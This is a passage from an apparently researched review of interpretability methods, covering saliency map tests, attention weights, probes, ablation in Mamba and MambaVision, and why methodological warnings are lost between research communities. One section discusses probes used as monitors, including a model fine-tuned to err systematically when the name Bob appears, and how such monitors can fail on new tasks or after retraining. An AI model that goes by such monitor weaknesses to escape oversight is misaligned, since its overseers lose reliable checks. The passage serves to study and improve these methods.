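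Angelakis warns against relying on cosine similarity for this reason, but also writes that integrated gradients is the most sensitive to the weights on all four measures used. The table contradicts this claim, since integrated gradients changed the most by cosine similarity but kept more of its top patches than any method except attention rollout. The comparison used only 28 maps per method, so small differences in the last two columns mean little, but the contrast between 0.999 and 0.096 is too large to be sampling error.

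None of these vision-transformer studies is a clear rediscovery, since the researchers knew the test and ran it. Their interpretations of the results have been less reliable. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found that a new interpretable vision transformer's maps had low similarity before and after randomisation, and took this to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". Low similarity is not enough to support that conclusion, because maps of random dots would also have low similarity.

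### What a pass or a failure establishes

A saliency map's failure on a randomisation test is informative if the randomisation changed the network's output and a correct map would have had to change too. In that case, the map's visible structure is not evidence of what the network learned. An engineer could not use the map to find a fault, because a faulty network and a sound one would produce the same picture. The map may still be right about the single input, as gradient times input was for the two linear models. A failure establishes much less if the output did not change or the image contains only one object.

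Passing the randomisation test shows that the weights affect the map. Checking whether they affect it in the right way requires a test with a known answer, such as the espresso and the baboon, or an intervention on the input with the precautions that ablation requires. The degree of change after randomisation does not measure quality, because noise changes the most.

Most of these tests would be easier to interpret if researchers also ran them on random dots and on the output of an edge detector, neither of which depends on the network. If random dots get the best score, the similarity measure favors noisy maps. If the edge detector does well when researchers blur or delete the top-scoring regions, that test is measuring the image rather than the network.

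## Which warnings hold on every architecture, and which change?

Warnings about what a method can establish hold on every architecture. For example, fitting a probe doesn't intervene on the network, so a successful probe never proves that the network uses the property the probe detects. Whether warnings about how networks react to missing or abnormal values apply depends on the network. Some are weaker on newer architectures, and others still hold but for different reasons.

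### Removing part of an image

Researchers usually test whether a classifier needs part of an image by replacing that part with black pixels. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) calls the resulting distortion *missingness bias* and compares a convolutional network (ResNet-50, 26 million weights) with a vision transformer (ViT-S, 22 million weights).

A convolutional network slides its filters over the whole image, so the image can't have a hole in it. A vision transformer treats the image as a set of patches, and each attention head computes a weighted average over them:

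output = Σᵢ exp(sᵢ)vᵢ / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ)

where vᵢ is the contribution of patch i and sᵢ is its score. If the researcher drops a patch, its term disappears from both sums. Suppose three patches have equal scores and each contributes 4. Dropping one leaves the average at 4. Blacking it out might change its contribution to −2, and the average would fall to 2 although the other patches are the same as before.

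The researchers removed more and more patches from 10,000 ImageNet pictures of 196 patches each, blacking them out for ResNet-50 and dropping them for ViT-S. With half of each picture missing, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, probably because of the pattern of black squares. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first, and once a quarter of the picture was black, the new predictions were mostly unrelated to the picture. ViT-S's predictions often stayed the same, and when they changed, the new class was usually related to the old one.

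The colour used to hide parts of an image can change the results of LIME, a common explanation method. LIME fills random regions with that colour, records the classifier's output each time, and fits a linear model to estimate how much each region matters. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight different colours. For ResNet-50, the top regions found with different colours agreed barely more than random choices would. The team then removed the top regions and counted how often the classifier's answer changed. On ResNet-50, removing the regions LIME had picked for that network changed the answer no more often than removing random regions or regions picked for a different network, while on ViT-S it changed the answer clearly more often than either.

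Training ResNet-50 on images with half of the patches blacked out, much like the benchmark that retrains networks on damaged images, largely fixed these problems. The same kind of training made little difference to ViT-S, so a researcher who drops patches can study the original transformer instead of a retrained one, which avoids the main drawback of retraining.

Dropping patches explains only part of the improvement. When Jain and colleagues blacked out patches for ViT-S too, it had more missingness bias than with dropped patches, but still much less than ResNet-50. The two networks were also trained differently, so architecture may not account for all of the remaining difference.

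Vision transformers still have the problem when researchers use black patches. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a transformer that correctly detects a brain tumour but answers "healthy" when irrelevant parts of the scan are black and the tumour is still visible. They correct the bias by leaving the network alone and training a linear function of its output scores z,

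R(z) = Wz + b

to reproduce, from the damaged image, the answer that the network gave on the intact one. This often reduced the shift in answers as much as retraining did, or more. For a constant shift towards "healthy", changing b would be enough. But the measure of success compares how often each class is predicted before and after the damage, and the right frequencies don't guarantee that each region gets the right importance.

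Sridhar and colleagues also tested XGBoost, a decision-tree method that accepts missing values directly. On two medical datasets, using this built-in support made the bias worse. Researchers therefore still need to test the effect of omitting an input, even on an architecture that supports it.

### Attention weights

The warning that attention weights are not explanations began with recurrent networks. Sarthak Jain and Wallace made the case in 2019 by studying simple recurrent models in which an attention mechanism averages the hidden states. According to *Improving Prediction Performance and Model Interpretability through Attention Mechanisms* (2023), words with high attention weights were not necessarily important according to gradients. Jain and Wallace also found very different attention weights that led to nearly the same prediction, and concluded that the original weights could not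 be the explanation.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that this search had treated the weights as independent of the parameters that compute them. We learn little about a network from alternative weights it would never produce. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the alternatives performed less reliably than the learned weights in Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiments. Also in 2019, Serrano and Smith removed words and checked whether the answer changed. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) reports their result that attention multiplied by its gradient predicted these changes better than attention alone.

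Researchers studying transformers found more specific reasons for caution and proposed a correction for each. Saphra and Wiegreffe list three of the papers with these corrections as longstanding solutions.

**Long inputs.** *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner et al., 2019) proves that an attention head's output does not determine its attention weights if the text is long enough. For example, if three tokens have the values 0, 1 and 2, the weights (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) both give an output of 1. Real heads average vectors rather than single numbers, so the problem needs more tokens. In GPT-2 small, whose heads use vectors of 64 numbers, it can arise in any text of more than about 65 tokens.

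Their correction, *effective attention*, removes the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. In the example, both sets of weights reduce to (0, 0.2, 0.4). The result is unique, but it adds up to 0.6, so the weights are no longer shares of a whole. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different projection that keeps the sum at 1.

The proof has the same weakness as the search by Jain and Wallace. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) points out that the proof does not account for how a transformer computes its attention weights. A head computes them from short query and key vectors, which limits the combinations of weights it can produce, so it may be unable to produce some of the alternatives.

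A token with a large attention weight contributes little if its vector is short. For example, a weight of 0.8 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.08, while a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 2 contributes 0.4. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore measure the length of the weighted vector, a correction that *Order in the Court* (2021) lists alongside effective attention.

In a transformer, the vector at a token's position also contains information from other tokens after the first layer. If a second-layer head gives position 1 a weight of 0.9, but 80% of the vector there came from position 2, then only 0.18 of the head's attention goes to the original first token. Abnar and Zuidema's attention rollout accounts for this by multiplying the weights through the layers, but it ignores the lengths of the vectors. An LSTM's hidden states also mix neighbouring words, so recurrent models had this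 problem too, but a transformer repeats the mixing in every layer.

By 2026 some researchers were routinely applying the warning. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined why language models sometimes use a word after being told not to. The models gave the forbidden word an average attention weight of 0.011 when they used it and 0.012 when they avoided it. The paper does not treat these similar weights as proof that the models processed the instruction the same way in both cases, because it describes attention as a routing signal that does not directly indicate what information a model uses.

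### Probes as detectors

A probe can be useful even if the network doesn't use the information the probe detects. For example, a probe used to flag false answers needs to predict well on new data, but it doesn't need to explain how the network works.

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tested whether a probe can find the correct answer in Mamba even when the model gives a wrong one. They repeated an experiment that Mallen and Belrose had designed for transformers, fine-tuning a 2.8-billion-parameter model to answer correctly when a prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. They then trained probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on hard questions with Bob.

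Each probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random true case above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. A logistic-regression probe averaged 0.76 on Mamba and 0.69 on a transformer of similar size, but scores varied widely between tasks. On Mamba, the probe scored 0.97 for sentiment, 0.50 for squaring numbers and 0.46 for modular arithmetic. A developer who tested it only on sentiment could therefore deploy a monitor that does no better than guessing on some kinds of arithmetic.

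The main test for a detector, then, is data that differ from the training data in the ways that matter in deployment. A control task is less important, because memorised labels would not help on new questions. If developers later retrain the model, it matters again whether the model uses the information the probe decodes. If the model does not use it, training can change or remove that signal without any visible change in behaviour, so the developers need to test the detector again after each update.

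### Recurrent and state-space language models

Paulo and colleagues also tried two other methods developed for transformers on Mamba and on RWKV, another modern recurrent architecture. Steering worked on both, though its effects on some behaviours were smaller than on transformers. The *tuned lens* also worked. It uses a trained linear map at each layer to predict the next word from the activations, and its predictions improved steadily with depth.

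In Mamba's early layers, the logit lens mostly returned the input word. Mamba uses the same matrix to turn words into vectors and vectors back into words, so a vector that has barely changed since the input decodes to the word it came from. Someone comparing Mamba with a transformer that has two separate matrices might mistake this for a difference in how the models process text.

These experiments tested whether the methods work on recurrent models, but not whether they give misleading results there. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) came closer to testing that. It looked for the circuit that a 370-million-parameter Mamba model uses to complete sentences with the right name. Setting layer outputs to zero and replacing layer inputs with those from another prompt both singled out layers 0 and 39 of the model's 48 layers.

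To find which layers needed to move information between tokens, they then blocked this movement in every layer and restored it one layer at a time until accuracy reached about 90%. Layer 39 was in every set of restored layers, but layer 0 was in only 18% of them. So layer 0 matters, but usually for what it does to each token separately. The ablations alone could not have distinguished this role from moving information between tokens.

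In a transformer, information moves between positions only through attention heads. In a Mamba layer, it moves through both the recurrent state and a short convolution over the last four tokens. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found that the convolution in layer 39 shifts each name one token forward before it enters the state. A researcher who patched the input to the state at the name's own position would miss the name and might conclude that the layer doesn't use it.

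Patching the state itself raises another problem. In a version with a single number, the state follows

hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + bₜxₜ

so a change of size d has shrunk after ten steps to the product of ten values of a, times d. If each a is 0.9, 35% of the change remains. If each is 0.5, only 0.1% remains. In Mamba the tokens determine a, so the same patch can look important or unimportant depending on the words that follow it. In a transformer, a later token can usually attend to a patched position directly, however far back it is. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists how to trace causal effects across state updates as an open question.

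The same review describes a complication in mixture-of-experts models, where a router sends each activation to a few of many feedforward blocks, called experts. Patching one layer can change which experts the router selects in later layers. The change in output then reflects both the patched information and the use of different experts. Repeating the patch with the original selection held fixed would help separate these effects, though it might pair activations with experts in ways that never occur in normal use.

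### What block ablation measures in MambaVision

MambaVision is an image classifier that combines Mamba blocks with attention blocks. In its smallest version, ablating one attention block lowered accuracy by 0.49 percentage points on average, and ablating one Mamba block lowered it by 0.18, so the attention blocks seem more important. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) tested whether this difference reflects what the blocks compute.

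Mean ablation replaces a block's output x with its mean x̄, which is the same as adding Δ = x̄ − x. Their *size-matched null* leaves x in place and adds the same numbers in a different order. If Δ is (3, −1, 0), the null might add (0, 3, −1). Both changes have the same length and enter the network at the same place, but the shuffled one no longer corresponds to what the block computed. The *content effect* is

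C = accuracy under the null − accuracy under the real ablation

A positive C means that the real ablation does more harm than a shuffled change of the same size.

The test covered three sizes of MambaVision on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with ten shuffles per block. Two vision transformers without Mamba blocks went through the same test as controls. DeiT-Small keeps the same resolution throughout, while Swin-T reduces it in stages, as MambaVision does. The content share in the last column compares the typical size of the content effects with the typical damage.

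| Model | Average damage per block (points) | Blocks with a significant content effect | Largest content effect, either sign (points) | Content share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MambaVision, small | 0.34 | 1 of 12 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| MambaVision, medium | 0.21 | 2 of 12 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| MambaVision, large | 0.11 | 1 of 15 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | 8 of 12 | 1.25 | 0.24 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | 7 of 12 | 8.75 | 0.91 |

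In the smallest MambaVision model, the average content effect was −0.016 points, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016. Ablating the block that looked most important lowered performance by 1.13 points, compared with 1.29 under the null. The test can detect content effects, since real ablations did up to 4.2 points more damage than the null in DeiT-Small and up to 1.0 in Swin-T.

Removing any one of MambaVision's blocks does little damage, which leaves little room for a content effect. Relative to that damage, the content effects are about as large as in Swin-T, so, as Kousar and Zia note, their small size doesn't show that MambaVision's blocks contain less of importance than those of other networks. It is safer to conclude that the ranking of the blocks mostly shows where the network is sensitive to disturbance. The researchers can't tell whether attention blocks are more sensitive because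 of their type or their position, since they always come after the Mamba blocks within a stage.

The null and the real ablation could also do the same damage for different reasons. The null keeps the block's output and adds noise to it, while the real ablation removes everything in the output that varies between images.

A shuffled change can itself be unusually harmful. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, the shuffled null caused a drop of 10.1 points and the real ablation a drop of only 1.4, which accounts for the 8.75 in the table. Shuffling can put large values into channels whose values are normally small, so Kousar and Zia also tried a null that flips the signs of randomly chosen channels without changing their magnitudes. On the smallest MambaVision, this null gave an average content effect of −0.005 points, nearly the same as with shuffling.

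Ablating all blocks of one type together changed the results. In the table, the aligned null uses the same shuffle for every block in a stage, so that its changes can still add up across blocks as the real ones do.

| Blocks in the smallest MambaVision | Sum of single ablations (points) | Ablated together (points) | Aligned null (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six Mamba blocks | 1.06 | 3.90 | 1.80 |
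| Six attention blocks | 2.96 | 20.58 | 7.81 |

Across the three model sizes, ablating a whole group of blocks did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the sum of ablating its blocks one at a time. For the aligned null, the same ratio was only 1.4 to 2.5. The blocks therefore carry content that the network needs, but single ablations mostly fail to reveal it. Redundancy also causes single ablations to miss content in language models. For pairs of blocks, the aligned null explained most of the extra damage, so only ablating whole groups clearly revealed the hidden content.

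Freezing the parameters that make a Mamba block respond to its input produced the same pattern. Freezing them in one block lowered performance by at most 0.23 points. Removing only their dependence on the image in all six blocks lowered it by 0.79 points, about a fifth of what the Mamba blocks contribute.

Kousar and Zia also found a version of the attention problem in Mamba blocks, which have no attention weights but can be rewritten as if they did. Distant patches affect accuracy even though most of the weight in these implicit attention maps lies on nearby ones. When they froze the Mamba blocks and cut off their response beyond the last 32 patches, accuracy fell by another 1.4 to 1.6 points.

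### Models that reason without words

Latent reasoning models do some of their intermediate reasoning in vectors, called latent thoughts, which they feed back into the network instead of writing text. Developers of two such models, Coconut and CODI, decoded patterns from these vectors and took the patterns as evidence of how the models reason. Coconut's thoughts seemed to explore several routes through a graph at once, and CODI's seemed to store the intermediate results of a calculation.

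In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) trained Coconut and CODI on GPT-2 small and added matched controls. One control followed Coconut's training schedule but replaced the fed-back vectors with fixed learned tokens, and it showed the same search pattern without any feedback. Another kept the feedback but mixed up the order of the training stages, and the pattern reversed. On arithmetic, the control without feedback matched the correct intermediate results more often than CODI did.

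They also removed the thoughts and measured accuracy:

| Model | Graph task | Graph task, thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Arithmetic, thoughts removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Control without feedback | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Control with mixed stages | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |

Coconut's search pattern appears on a task it solves equally well without thoughts. The arithmetic results are harder to interpret because Coconut's large drop when the thoughts were removed may partly reflect a prompt format it no longer saw late in training. The control with mixed stages kept seeing other formats during training, which may be why it improved without the thoughts.

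Aswal and colleagues argue that thoughts can influence an answer to different degrees, even when the model doesn't need them. On the graph task, they amplified by up to 100 times the directions to which the model's loss was most sensitive. In Coconut and the control without feedback, this changed more answers than amplifying random directions did. They acknowledge that such strong amplification may push the model far off-distribution, so the result is better evidence of how thoughts could affect answers than of how they normally do.

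A more optimistic study, *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026), also found that models rarely need their latent thoughts on logic problems. Where the thoughts were necessary, the expected reasoning steps could be decoded for up to 65% to 93% of correct answers. Removing those thoughts hurt performance, which makes it more plausible that the decoded steps matter. But the control without feedback also produced decodable steps, so their presence does not show that feedback created them.

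This case counts as a rediscovery. Researchers had known since 2018 that decoding needs a comparison with a network that lacks the proposed mechanism. The original claims about latent thoughts lacked matched controls, and Aswal and colleagues then found the same patterns in such controls.

### What to recheck on a new architecture

| Warning | Assumption behind it | What to recheck |
| --- | --- | --- |
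| A network may not use what a probe finds | Fitting a probe involves no intervention, which is true of every architecture | Which interventions suit the architecture. For a detector, accuracy on new kinds of data |
| A high score may not reflect learning | The input, the architecture or the method can produce the score | The score of the same architecture with random weights, or with the same training but without the proposed mechanism |
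| Removing part of an input distorts the output | The network must receive something in place of the missing part | Whether it can omit the part, and whether its answers still shift when it does |
| Ablation damage is not a measure of lost information | Later layers react to abnormal values | Damage from a change of the same size at the same place |
| A small drop does not make a component unimportant | Other components can compensate | Damage from removing whole groups, compared with an aligned null |
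| Attention weights are not contributions | Vectors differ in length, layers mix positions, and long inputs allow several sets of weights | Where the architecture mixes positions, and whether cutting off small weights changes the output |
| A patch may miss its target or change more than intended | Information stays at its own position and follows a fixed route | Convolutions that shift information, states that fade, and routers that select different experts |
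| A saliency map may mostly show the input | Image structure can reach the map even through random weights | Maps after full randomisation, using more than one measure of similarity |

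## Why were the warnings not passed on?

Researchers did pass on many of the warnings. Recent papers on transformers usually cite an earlier source for the pitfalls they describe, but that source tends to be recent too, and to come from a neighbouring group. Some researchers also know about a warning but still leave out the control that addresses it.

### A split between two communities

The best-known explanation is that two groups studied language models without reading each other's work. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who had both published in the older group, describe how this happened. The older group, researchers in natural language processing, began to analyse the inner structure of language networks around 2016 and had its own workshop by 2018. The control tasks for probes and the debate about attention weights came from this group.

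Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a network, began separately in computer vision. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, introduced the name in 2020 to distinguish this work from saliency maps, which were under growing criticism. Most machine-learning researchers paid little attention to language at the time. At a leading machine-learning conference that year, papers citing the main computer-vision conference outnumbered those citing any of the main language-processing conferences by more than three to one.

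Olah's group turned to language models in 2021, and others followed. Many newcomers came to the field from outside language processing, or from outside machine learning altogether, because they worried about the risks of advanced AI. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on blogs, forums and chat servers, and some opposed formal publication because it might speed up dangerous capabilities. Many researchers in the older group did not know this work existed.

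In popular guides to mechanistic interpretability, the earliest readings on language models often dated from 2021 or 2022. A newcomer who relied on such a guide could easily miss control tasks (2019) and amnesic probing (2020). One guide credited activation patching to the 2022 paper by Meng and colleagues, although two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. The field's founders almost certainly knew about the criticism of saliency maps, but the warnings about probes came from a literature they had not contributed to.

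In 2023 a critic within the AI-safety community made the harsher charge that its interpretability researchers kept redoing older work under new names. For example, they used "polysemanticity" and "superposition" for problems that others had studied as "entanglement" since 2012. Some had also developed a probe trained on pairs of true and false statements without engaging with the existing literature on probes. The critic had also often heard people advise junior researchers to start projects rather than spend much time reading.

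Several readers thought this was overstated. They replied that two groups can work on one topic without doing the same technical work, that a new formulation can help a field, and that nobody can read everything. The critic acknowledged that a 2022 paper on superposition had discussed the older work much more thoroughly. Most of the examples concern ideas rather than warnings, so they show that there was isolation but not that it led to errors. The neglected literature on probes is more relevant because it contains the controls.

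The split came too late to explain the clearest early rediscovery. The 2019 work that assigned linguistic processing to particular layers of BERT and the 2020 work that challenged it both came from researchers in natural language processing, while the earlier warning came from neuroscience. At least one warning about ablation was also passed on despite the split. A 2023 paper by Zhang and Neel Nanda, a leading figure in mechanistic interpretability, cited the older work.

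### Where the citations lead

A paper's citations show which earlier warnings reached it and where they came from. Two papers on ablation and patching serve as examples. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) studied how circuit scores depend on choices such as the replacement value used in ablation. *reward-lens* (2026) describes a software library for analysing reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training.

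| Warning | Early statements | Later work on transformers | Earlier work it credits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A successful probe does not show use | Brain imaging (Ritchie and colleagues, 2017), LSTMs (Ravichander and colleagues, 2020) | Sakata and colleagues, 2026 | Amnesic probing on BERT |
| | | Tiwari and colleagues, 2026 | Amnesic probing and other language-model work, but no neuroscience |
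| Abnormal values distort an ablation or patch | Shuffled inputs to statistical models (from 2007), image classifiers (Hooker and colleagues, 2018) | Zhang and Nanda, 2023 | Hooker and colleagues, and Hase and colleagues |
| | | *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, 2024 | Zhang and Nanda, and Kevin Wang's circuit paper |
| | | *reward-lens*, 2026 | Grant and colleagues, 2025 |
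| A saliency map may mostly show the input | Convolutional image classifiers (Nie and colleagues, Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) | *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, 2025 | Adebayo and colleagues |
| | | *Playing the Network Backward*, 2026 | Adebayo and colleagues, and the later correction by Binder and colleagues |

The warning about saliency maps was passed on best. Researchers moved from convolutional networks to transformers, but they stayed in computer vision and kept citing the original test. The warning about probes also spread well within language research, but its older form in neuroscience did not reach Tiwari and colleagues. Every few years, papers on ablation start crediting a more recent source for the warning. There are exceptions, such as Kousar and Zia, who cite warnings about transformers as well as the older problem of removing parts of an image.

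Citing a recent source does no harm if it contains everything that matters, but a warning can change as it is retold. *reward-lens* credits Grant and colleagues with showing that a "non-trivial fraction" of large patching effects are spurious. Grant and colleagues constructed examples of such effects but did not estimate how common they are.

The library turns the warning into an automatic check. It measures how far a patched activation a lies from the component's normal activations, which have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ:

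D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

By default, the library flags any activation with D above 2. It labels the activation "pernicious" if the patch also changed the output by at least 10% of the original difference.

A threshold of 2 makes sense for a single number, which is rarely more than two standard deviations from its mean. But for a vector of d numbers, the average of D² over normal activations is exactly d, so with d = 768, a typical normal activation has a D of about √768 ≈ 28. The check as written would flag almost every activation, patched or not. A higher threshold might not help, since distance did worse than guessing in Liu and Chen's tests.

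Corrections to a warning can also fail to be passed on. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a reporting checklist for methods that score inputs, presents the randomisation tests for saliency maps as necessary but not sufficient. Yona and Greenfeld had pointed out in 2021 that even "necessary" is too strong for pictures of a single object. *Playing the Network Backward* took more account of the later criticism and left out a similarity measure because of it.

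### Three audits of published papers

Citing a warning is easier than acting on it. Three position papers from 2026 examined what researchers do in practice.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, looked for identification assumptions, the conditions under which a result supports a causal claim. For example, a causal claim based on activation patching assumes that the patch does not work through a dormant pathway. Two coders assessed 30 papers and recorded no section devoted to these assumptions in any of them. However, they saw only titles, abstracts and details such as the venue, so they could not tell whether the full papers had such a section.

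A smaller audit in the same paper is better evidence, because its single coder searched the main text. None of the ten papers had a section dedicated to the assumptions, six discussed them in part, and four did not state them. Lin and Liu chose these papers deliberately, so the numbers don't describe the field as a whole. They also took their standard from econometrics, where authors routinely state such assumptions. The missing sections show that interpretability has no such convention, but they don't show that the researchers were unaware of the assumptions.

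The two coders often disagreed. On how far a paper disclosed its assumptions, they agreed in 57% of cases. Cohen's kappa adjusts such a figure for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The raters' κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.26, and chance alone would have produced about 42% agreement. They also looked for papers that treated a good score, such as a high score for how well a circuit reproduces a model's behaviour, as proof of the cause. Of the 30 papers, 19 or 26 did this, depending on how disagreements were settled.

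By the lower count, all six papers on SAEs did this, but only two of the seven on activation patching did. Lin and Liu suggest that published warnings about patching made researchers less likely to do it. However, this rests on only 13 abstracts, and the patching count may be lower because some of those papers are themselves critiques. In the smaller audit, the only two papers that clearly separated scores from assumptions were critiques.

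Lin and Liu also fault Kevin Wang and colleagues for not addressing the problem of dormant pathways. But Makelov and colleagues demonstrated that problem only after Wang's paper appeared, so the omission was not a failure to pass on a warning.

Joshi and colleagues used language models to estimate that about half of claims are worded too strongly (53.5% of 185 scored claims). One model made the main annotations under human oversight. Seven models then repeated the classification and gave figures from 34% to 66%. The model used for the main annotations gave only 42% when it repeated the task with a fixed prompt.

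The figure also depends on what a few verbs mean. The annotators' instructions treat "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, so describing a probing result with that word counts as overclaiming by two rungs. Yet the paper's checklist for authors lists "X encodes Y" as a claim of association, and by that definition the same description would not be an overclaim. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing their rate as evidence that the findings are unreliable.

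Overly strong wording was about as common in the rest of the papers (52.9%) as in abstracts (53.3%), so lack of space is probably not the main reason for it.

The largest audit, in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas, Semenova and colleagues, 2026), covers explanation methods in general. It used a language model to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. The model classified 77% of the papers as proposing a new method and 56% as claiming to test faithfulness, meaning whether an explanation matches what the network does.

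People checked 25 of the model's answers and agreed with 22 (88%). There were 20 different questions, so each was checked about once, and the model's accuracy on faithfulness is unknown. If the model was wrong about 12% of papers, always in the same direction, the true share could be as low as 44% or as high as 68%. A paper may also base its claim on a test that deletes parts of the input, which has all the problems of ablation.

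Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. When asked why they chose a method, 18 cited ease of implementation or good documentation, 16 cited popularity, and only 10 cited rigorous research behind it. Eight had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. The sample is small and may overrepresent people who like these methods. Still, the answers suggest that warnings can get lost when people pick a method for its convenient software and never read the papers that criticise it.

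The position paper argues that the core issue is a mismatch between the goals of explanations and how people test and use them, "not awareness". But in its own survey, 15 of the 34 respondents said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, which suggests that a lack of knowledge is part of the problem. People can know that explanations may mislead without knowing which control to run.

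### How critiques and qualifications spread elsewhere

Other sciences also have trouble passing on criticism. In 2011 Banobi, Branch and Hilborn studied seven prominent fisheries papers that other scientists had rebutted. F1000's *Rebut this–nobody will take any notice* reports that the seven papers had received 2,982 citations, while their 24 rebuttals had received 323. On average, an original received 17 times as many citations per year as a rebuttal. Citations of the originals did not fall after the rebuttals appeared. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is something fishy going on?* (2011), only 5% of citations of the originals were critical, and scientists who cited an original without a rebuttal accepted it uncritically.

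A reader of that article suggested a more favourable interpretation, that scientists who accept a rebuttal may stop citing both it and the original paper, which would leave mostly citations from people who were not convinced or never saw the rebuttal. A paper can also cite a study neutrally without repeating its disputed claim. *Citation patterns of a controversial and high-impact paper* (Branch, 2013) examined 664 papers that cited a study known for projecting the collapse of all marine fisheries by 2048, and found that only 11% mentioned that projection.

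Seven papers from one field are weak evidence about interpretability, and the saliency tests fared very differently, with researchers still citing and running them eight years later. One possible reason is that inventors of a new method can run a test on it and report the result, whereas they can only learn what not to believe from a rebuttal.

Readers can also miss a paper's qualifications if they read only a summary. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts. They counted a conclusion as broad if it dropped a quantifier such as "many", put a past-tense result in the present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation. For example, "the treatment helped most patients in the trial" might become "the treatment helps patients".

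Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them contained 65 such conclusions, and 80 when it was prompted to avoid inaccuracies. For full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in experts' summaries. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they drew broad conclusions. But neither did three Claude models' summaries of abstracts differ significantly from the originals.

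Newer models have since replaced all ten, and the study did not cover interpretability papers. The early lapses with probes also happened before researchers commonly read chatbot summaries of papers. Even so, such summaries may weaken warnings today, especially warnings that consist mostly of qualifications, such as "this holds for one replacement value on one set of prompts".

### Researchers who knew the warning

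Researchers sometimes know about a warning and still leave out the control it calls for. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) used probes to study what models' activations reveal about the characters in words. Its list of limitations includes both of the main warnings about probes: the probes are correlational, so the experiments do not show whether the model uses the information, and there was no control with random labels.

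That was a reasonable choice for exploratory work. They tested their probes on words absent from training, so memorised labels could not help and a control task was less necessary. The paper's wording is less careful. Its subtitle refers to a "word store", and Joshi and colleagues count "stores" as a verb that makes a counterfactual claim. Someone who reads only the title therefore gets a stronger claim than the limitations support.

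Other apparent repetitions are tests that a new architecture needs. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects in images. In the middle layers, the tokens for patches containing objects affected the answer, although a probe could only weakly decode the count from them. In the last layers, a probe could decode the count accurately from these tokens, but they no longer affected the answer. The paper suggests that attention has by then moved the information to the token from which the network reads its answer.

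Neuroscientists had already found both kinds of mismatch in the brain, but no study of brains or LSTMs could have shown which layers of a vision transformer they occur in. Kousar and Zia's measurements on MambaVision were needed for the same reason.

Incentives may also encourage strong claims and discourage controls. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe how funding and student interest led researchers in the older group to adopt the label "mechanistic". In the papers Joshi and colleagues examined, overly strong wording was more common in work on circuits (64% of claims in an average paper) than in applied work (35%), where success depends on how well a system performs. Circuit researchers may feel pressure to present a result as the discovery of a mechanism, or they may have learned this vocabulary from each other. To separate these explanations, one could give reviewers the same result in strong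 and in cautious wording and compare their scores.

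## How can a warning be made to travel with its method?

Researchers are most likely to act on a warning if it comes with a named test that is easy to run. Control tasks for probes and randomisation tests for saliency maps both spread this way. Newer proposals would build checks into software, require authors to disclose their assumptions, or test methods on shared benchmarks, but there is hardly any evidence yet on whether these prevent errors. The closest thing to a track record comes from brain imaging, where standard software produced false results for years despite a famous warning.

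### Controls that belong to the method

Some methods include a control in their published procedure. TCAV, which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, tests whether a concept such as "striped" affects an image classifier's decisions. It trains a linear classifier to separate activations on striped images from activations on random ones, and uses the linear classifier's weights as the direction for "striped". For zebras, the TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which moving the activations slightly in this direction raises the image classifier's zebra output. Any direction gives a score, so the procedure repeats the training with many sets of random images and also computes scores for directions that separate random images from each other. A concept is accepted only if its scores differ significantly from the random ones.

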